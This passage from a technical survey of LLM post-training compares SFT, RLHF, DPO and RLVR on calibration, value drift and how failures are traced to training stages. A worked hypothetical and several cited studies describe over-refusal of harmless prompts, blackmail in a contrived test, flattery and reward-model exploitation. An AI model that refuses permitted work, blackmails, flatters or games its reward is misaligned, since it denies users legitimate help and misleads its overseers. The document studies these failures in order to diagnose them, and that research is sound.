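where q is the share of the 50 that were right. If 60% were right, the target is 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.6. The model learned the confidence values from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the right ones, so it did not imitate its own mistakes. Training used maths problems, and the tests covered maths and general question answering:

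| Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE / AUROC | Other tasks: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.315 / 0.732 | 0.515 / 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 / 0.799 | 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RL with the confidence reward | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RL with the confidence reward | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence more realistic on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who looked only at ECE would have missed this decline. The combination was best on every measure, although its ECE of 0.18 on other tasks is still substantial.

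DPO can also correct a model's confidence if the preference pairs are built for it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to break long answers into separate claims, each with a stated confidence. An automatic checker compared the claims with retrieved evidence. A larger model then corrected the stated confidence and the reasoning behind it, but left the claims alone. The corrected version became the chosen response and the original the rejected one, so the two differed mainly in confidence.

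On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, this step raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 and the share of correct claims from 78.1% to 82.5%. ECE hardly changed (0.157 to 0.159), and the Brier score got slightly worse. GRPO with a reward for calibration alone lowered ECE to 0.136 but left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.602. Liu and Wang prefer DPO because they consider AUROC more informative. That is reasonable for an application that only needs to discard the least reliable claims, but ECE also matters if users will read the confidence percentages. Training on pairs this similar can cause likelihood displacement, but the rise in accuracy suggests that any displacement here was mostly harmless.

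Huang and colleagues instead changed the DPO loss so that it stops rewarding a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses once the gap reaches a limit. The limit is lower for prompts on which the reference model is less certain. After eight passes over the data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with this loss and 2,409 with standard DPO, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the counts were 1,591 and 1,630, a difference of only 2%. Stopping standard DPO after one pass would therefore have avoided most of the extra errors. It would also have given a lower ECE (0.282) than the modified loss did after eight passes (0.332).

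## Finding which stage caused a failure

A finished model shows the combined effect of all its training, so over-refusal, for example, could come from the demonstrations, the reward model, the preference pairs or even the system prompt. To tell these apart, a developer has to compare checkpoints and then repeat the suspected stage with one thing changed. Repeating a stage takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with tests that need no training.

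### Tracing an invented case of over-refusal

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company has trained an assistant with SFT, then RLHF, then RLVR, and users complain that it refuses harmless requests. The company writes 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, adds 200 harmful prompts, and tests every checkpoint on all 600. The harmful prompts let it check whether a stage has only moved the threshold for refusing.

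Every checkpoint has to be tested with the same prompt format. The final model declines 24% of the harmless prompts with the product's system prompt and 18% without it, so a better system prompt could remove about six points without retraining. The company runs the remaining tests with the same chat template and no system prompt. Comparing any checkpoint with the base model would require a plain prompt for both.

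Every checkpoint also gets the same token limit, high enough for it to finish its answer. With a limit of 50 tokens, a response that opens with a long warning and then helps would look like a refusal. When the measure itself depends on length, as average token confidence does, developers should compare responses of similar length. Matching by length would be a mistake when measuring refusals, because they tend to be short and many would be discarded.

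| Checkpoint | Harmless prompts declined | Harmful prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 6% | 88% |
| After RLHF | 19% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 18% | 92% |

With 400 prompts, the 13-point rise during RLHF has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the rise is clearly real. The one-point drop during RLVR could easily be due to chance.

Next, the company checks the reward model. For each harmless prompt, a writer prepares a helpful answer and a polite refusal of similar length and tone, so that neither scores higher because of its style. The reward model wrongly scores the refusal higher on 120 of the 400 prompts. These are 96 of the 160 prompts (60%) that contain a violent word such as "kill", and 24 of the other 240 (10%).

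A general benchmark might not have revealed this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two 13-billion-parameter reward models, which scored 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench. The policy trained with the higher-scoring reward model did slightly worse on average across 11 other benchmarks (61.6 compared with 62.2).

The company then reads the preference pairs whose prompts are closest to those the model wrongly declined. It finds them by converting prompts into embeddings, vectors that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. This search leads it to 900 pairs, out of 40,000, whose prompts contain a violent word. In 870 of them the chosen response is a refusal. Nearly all these prompts were harmful, so the labels were right, but the reward model was trained on hardly any harmless prompts with the same words.

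That cause is plausible but not yet proven. To test it, the company repeats the preference stage from the same SFT checkpoint. In one run it replaces 900 ordinary pairs with new ones in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt containing a violent word is preferred to a refusal. In another it keeps the original pairs and uses DPO. It also repeats the original run with a different random seed to see how much the result varies by chance.

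| Preference stage | Harmless prompts declined | Harmful prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, RLHF | 19% | 93% |
| Original pairs, RLHF, new seed | 18% | 93% |
| Corrected pairs, RLHF | 8% | 92% |
| Original pairs, DPO | 16% | 91% |

The corrected pairs remove 11 of the 13 points while refusals of harmful prompts hardly change, so the model has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The three-point improvement from DPO is too small to distinguish from chance. The company should therefore correct its data and keep its current training method.

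If the company had changed both the pairs and the method in one run, it would not have known which change helped. The comparison of SFT and ORPO by Nguyen and colleagues has this problem. Even when only the method changes, DPO and PPO with the same β can end up at very different distances from the reference model, so the company should compare runs with similar KL divergence. Otherwise one model may refuse less only because training changed it less.

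### Replacing suspicious examples

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows that replacing the examples nearest to a failure is a more reliable test than deleting them. Gemini models sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. To study this habit, the company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The model picked up the habit when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used Olmo's original responses to the same prompts.

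A date appeared in one or both responses to 734 of the prompts. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, even though Gemini had still written all the others. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The remaining responses were apparently enough to cause the confusion, and after the deletion no example showed the model what to do instead. The team could not identify what in those responses caused it.

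The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, where the decisive subset was 540 prompts that led to role play. That result is harder to interpret because nearly every other replacement they tried also changed the blackmail rate. A developer who replaces a suspicious subset should therefore also replace an unrelated subset of the same size. If both replacements help equally, the improvement is not specific to the suspicious examples.

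### Which stage sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints to find out when a model acquires the values it expresses. They ran SFT on four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, using either WildChat or Alpaca. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO with preference pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

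During SFT, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five responses per question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each response was to express support, neutrality or opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses by hand and found 92% agreement.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left the probability of a neutral stance almost unchanged and raised that of a supportive stance by 0.15. The models had largely adopted the stances in their training data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of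 the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the later effect of preference training as minimal, which is fair for some combinations of method and topic but too strong in general. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate change, both larger than the shift from SFT on Alpaca.

The chosen and rejected responses in the two preference datasets mostly expressed similar stances, so the pairs provided little signal for changing the model's stances. To test whether this similarity limited the change, the researchers had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supporting response marked as chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 in the smaller Llama model, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only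 part of the way towards opposition.

The experiment separates the effect of the data from the effect of the method, as the invented company did. New pairs made large shifts possible under DPO, and when the pairs stayed the same, the size of the shift depended on the algorithm. But PPO's lack of movement was partly due to its settings, because a smaller KL weight allowed larger shifts.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The same interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the later stages. The two versions of each model scored about the same on over-refusal, unsafe answers and several other safety tests. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not hold for other model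 families or future versions of Gemini.

A behaviour introduced by SFT may have originated in another model's training. The neutral responses in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already post-trained. A habit that one model acquired in reinforcement learning can therefore enter another through SFT. By testing the second model's checkpoints, a researcher could tell that SFT introduced the habit, but not why the demonstrations contained it.

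### When earlier training decides how much a later stage damages

Two checkpoints can behave almost identically and still respond very differently to the next stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* with OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They took a checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six versions of it on another 500 million tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and criticism or revisions of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

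After SFT, the web-text and safety-text versions differed by only about one percentage point in refusals of harmful requests, instruction following and general ability. The safety version was not ahead on any of them. DPO then reduced refusals in both, but by different amounts:

| Harmful prompts | Refusal lost, web text last (points) | Refusal lost, safety text last (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
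| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, harmful half | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

GRPO training also reduced refusal, so DPO alone was not the cause. Both versions learned equally well to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version. Neither kind of training was meant to change refusals.

The order of the text mattered too. Two further versions were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The version trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points under DPO, compared with 35.9 for the version trained on it first.

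In the web version, skipping DPO would have prevented all 32.2 points of the loss, and ending pretraining with safety text would have prevented 8.2 of the same points. These contributions add up to more than the whole loss, so it can't be divided into separate shares for DPO and pretraining. Comparing checkpoints can therefore establish that refusals fell during DPO, but not that the same DPO run would do as much damage to another model, or that its pairs are the only thing worth changing.

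The effect in this experiment would be small for models trained at full scale. When Lu and colleagues inserted the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the advantage of safety text was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between runs. After 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was about 0.5 points. The inserted text was then about 0.01% of the earlier training, compared with 1% in the main experiment. A developer could restore the 1% by ending a 4-trillion-token run with 40 billion tokens of safety text, but nobody has tested whether the effect would return.

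The retained refusals also had a drawback, since the safety version declined harmless prompts more often. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' outputs were.

Larger models show the same dependence on the starting point in ordinary preference training. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on the same SFT data and ran DPO on both with the same code preference dataset and settings. Both gained about 12 points on HumanEval, a coding test, but on a benchmark of science questions Llama's score fell from 55.0% to 45.1%, while Qwen's stayed at about 59%. A developer who tested only one model would have seen no problem with Qwen, but might have blamed the dataset for Llama's drop.

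With two starting checkpoints, developers can run both versions of a stage on each, for four runs in total. If the corrected data helps equally on both checkpoints, the fault lies mainly in the data. If it helps on only one, the earlier training matters as well. Putting each candidate checkpoint through a short trial of the next stage before choosing one takes less compute. Tests of the SFT checkpoints alone would have missed the difference that Lu and colleagues found.

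### Does the data matter more than the method?

If most failures come from the data, comparing methods is a poor use of a developer's time. Ivison and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Its average score was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. On the five datasets where they also tried PPO, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average.

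Comparing a range of 9.5 points with an average difference of 0.7 exaggerates the importance of data, because the range depends on the best and worst of 14 options. A fairer comparison is limited to the five datasets that the researchers used with both methods. Under DPO, the scores for any two of these datasets differ by an average of 2.9 points. By that measure, the choice of dataset still mattered about four times as much as the choice of algorithm.

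Average scores can hide the failures that developers are trying to trace, however. These are some of the results behind them, with DPO first and PPO second in each cell:

| Preference data | Average | Safety | Truthfulness | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 91.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 / 55.9 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 45.9 / 46.4 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 / 58.7 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 39.0 / 45.6 |
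| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 45.9 / 47.7 |

Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score under both methods, so the data was clearly a cause. The method also mattered, because the score fell by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. With Nectar, the two methods' averages differ by only 0.3, but this hides differences on individual skills. DPO made the model worse at coding and PPO did not, while DPO scored eight points higher than PPO on truthfulness.

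Djuhera and colleagues also emphasise data. They used the same DPO settings with five public datasets, and the Llama model's average score rose from 50.1 to between 50.2 and 54.0, depending on the dataset. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model's scores matched the label for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. The reward model may be wrong about some of the other pairs, but a mixture filtered partly by its scores did better than the best original dataset and was 30% smaller. The study shows that data matters a great deal, but not that it matters more than the algorithm, because they used only DPO.

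### What a shared formula implies

Another argument against blaming particular methods is that they are all versions of one method. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, present SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning samples a response and pushes its log-probability up in proportion to its reward. For a demonstration y*, the SFT update can take the same form:

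$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^{*}\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the sampled response exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The reward for sampling the demonstration is therefore 10 if the model gives it a probability of one in ten, and a million if the probability is one in a million.

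This helps explain why SFT pushes the model so strongly towards text it gives a low probability, including facts it hasn't learned. It also suggests a remedy called DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 1% has a hundredth of its usual influence. DFT should also make the model slower to learn anything surprising, even when the developer wants the model to learn it.

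The equivalence between SFT and reinforcement learning holds for each update but not for the objective as a whole. The average reward is the demonstration's probability multiplied by one over that probability, so it is 1 for every policy that gives the demonstration a nonzero probability, and there is nothing to maximise. The two methods match only if the reward changes after every update. Jiang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that combining SFT and reinforcement learning "ultimately collapses to the RL objective".

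Other papers unify the updates directly. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) writes them, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The methods differ in where the responses come from and in the weight w_t of each token. In SFT, the responses are demonstrations and every weight is positive. In RLVR, the policy generates the responses and wrong answers get negative weights. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) divides the update into four factors and uses them to design a method that combines SFT with reinforcement learning.

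A shared formula makes it easier to transfer a remedy from one method to another, but it does not make their failures the same, because those depend on the parts the formula leaves open. Even a part that looks harmless can affect how a method fails. For example, the factor 1/|y| is the same division by length that lets wrong answers grow longer under GRPO.

Raheja and Pochhi also place the preference methods in one framework and trace each failure to a particular combination of preference model, regularisation and data. The framework is not yet a reliable guide, though, because they attribute mode collapse to an overly strong KL penalty in one place and to weak regularisation in another.

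RLHF and DPO are more closely connected, because under the ideal conditions described earlier they share the same best policy, so both would inherit any fault in the preferences. If raters prefer flattery, for example, the best policy under either method will flatter. The two methods can still fail differently in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that they approach the shared solution by different paths and at different speeds, and real training with limited data may not reach it. Along the way, DPO can produce likelihood displacement, and RLHF can produce a policy that exploits the reward model's errors.

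Developers can use this distinction by training with both methods on the same pairs. A failure that appears under both probably comes from the pairs or the shared SFT checkpoint, while one that appears under only one method probably comes from that method or its settings.

### What outsiders cannot check

If the invented company had released only its final model, outsiders could still discover that it declined 18% of the harmless prompts and that most of the refusals involved violent words. But they could not learn that the rate had been 6% after SFT, score pairs with the reward model, find the 870 refusals in the data, or repeat the preference stage. If the company offered the model only through its own service, they might also be unable to remove the system prompt, and would then measure a refusal rate of 24%.

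Access to the base model helps somewhat, because outsiders can then measure the total change from post-training and may also learn something about the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activations in ways that reveal the subject. General post-training covers thousands of subjects, so its traces are likely to be harder to read. Even a trace that clearly showed what the model had learned would not show whether it learned it from demonstrations or from preferences.

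With intermediate checkpoints, outsiders could find the stage at which a failure appears. To find out why it appears, they would also need the training data, the reward model and the settings. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that they would need a description of the last text used in pretraining as well. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish these. Djuhera and colleagues note that most do not disclose their preference pairs, and researchers could make the Gemini comparison only because they worked at the company that had trained the models.

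Much of the public evidence about individual stages therefore comes from a few open projects, such as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose published checkpoints let researchers see confident errors increase at every stage. Outsiders cannot test whether the largest companies' models acquire the same faults in the same way.
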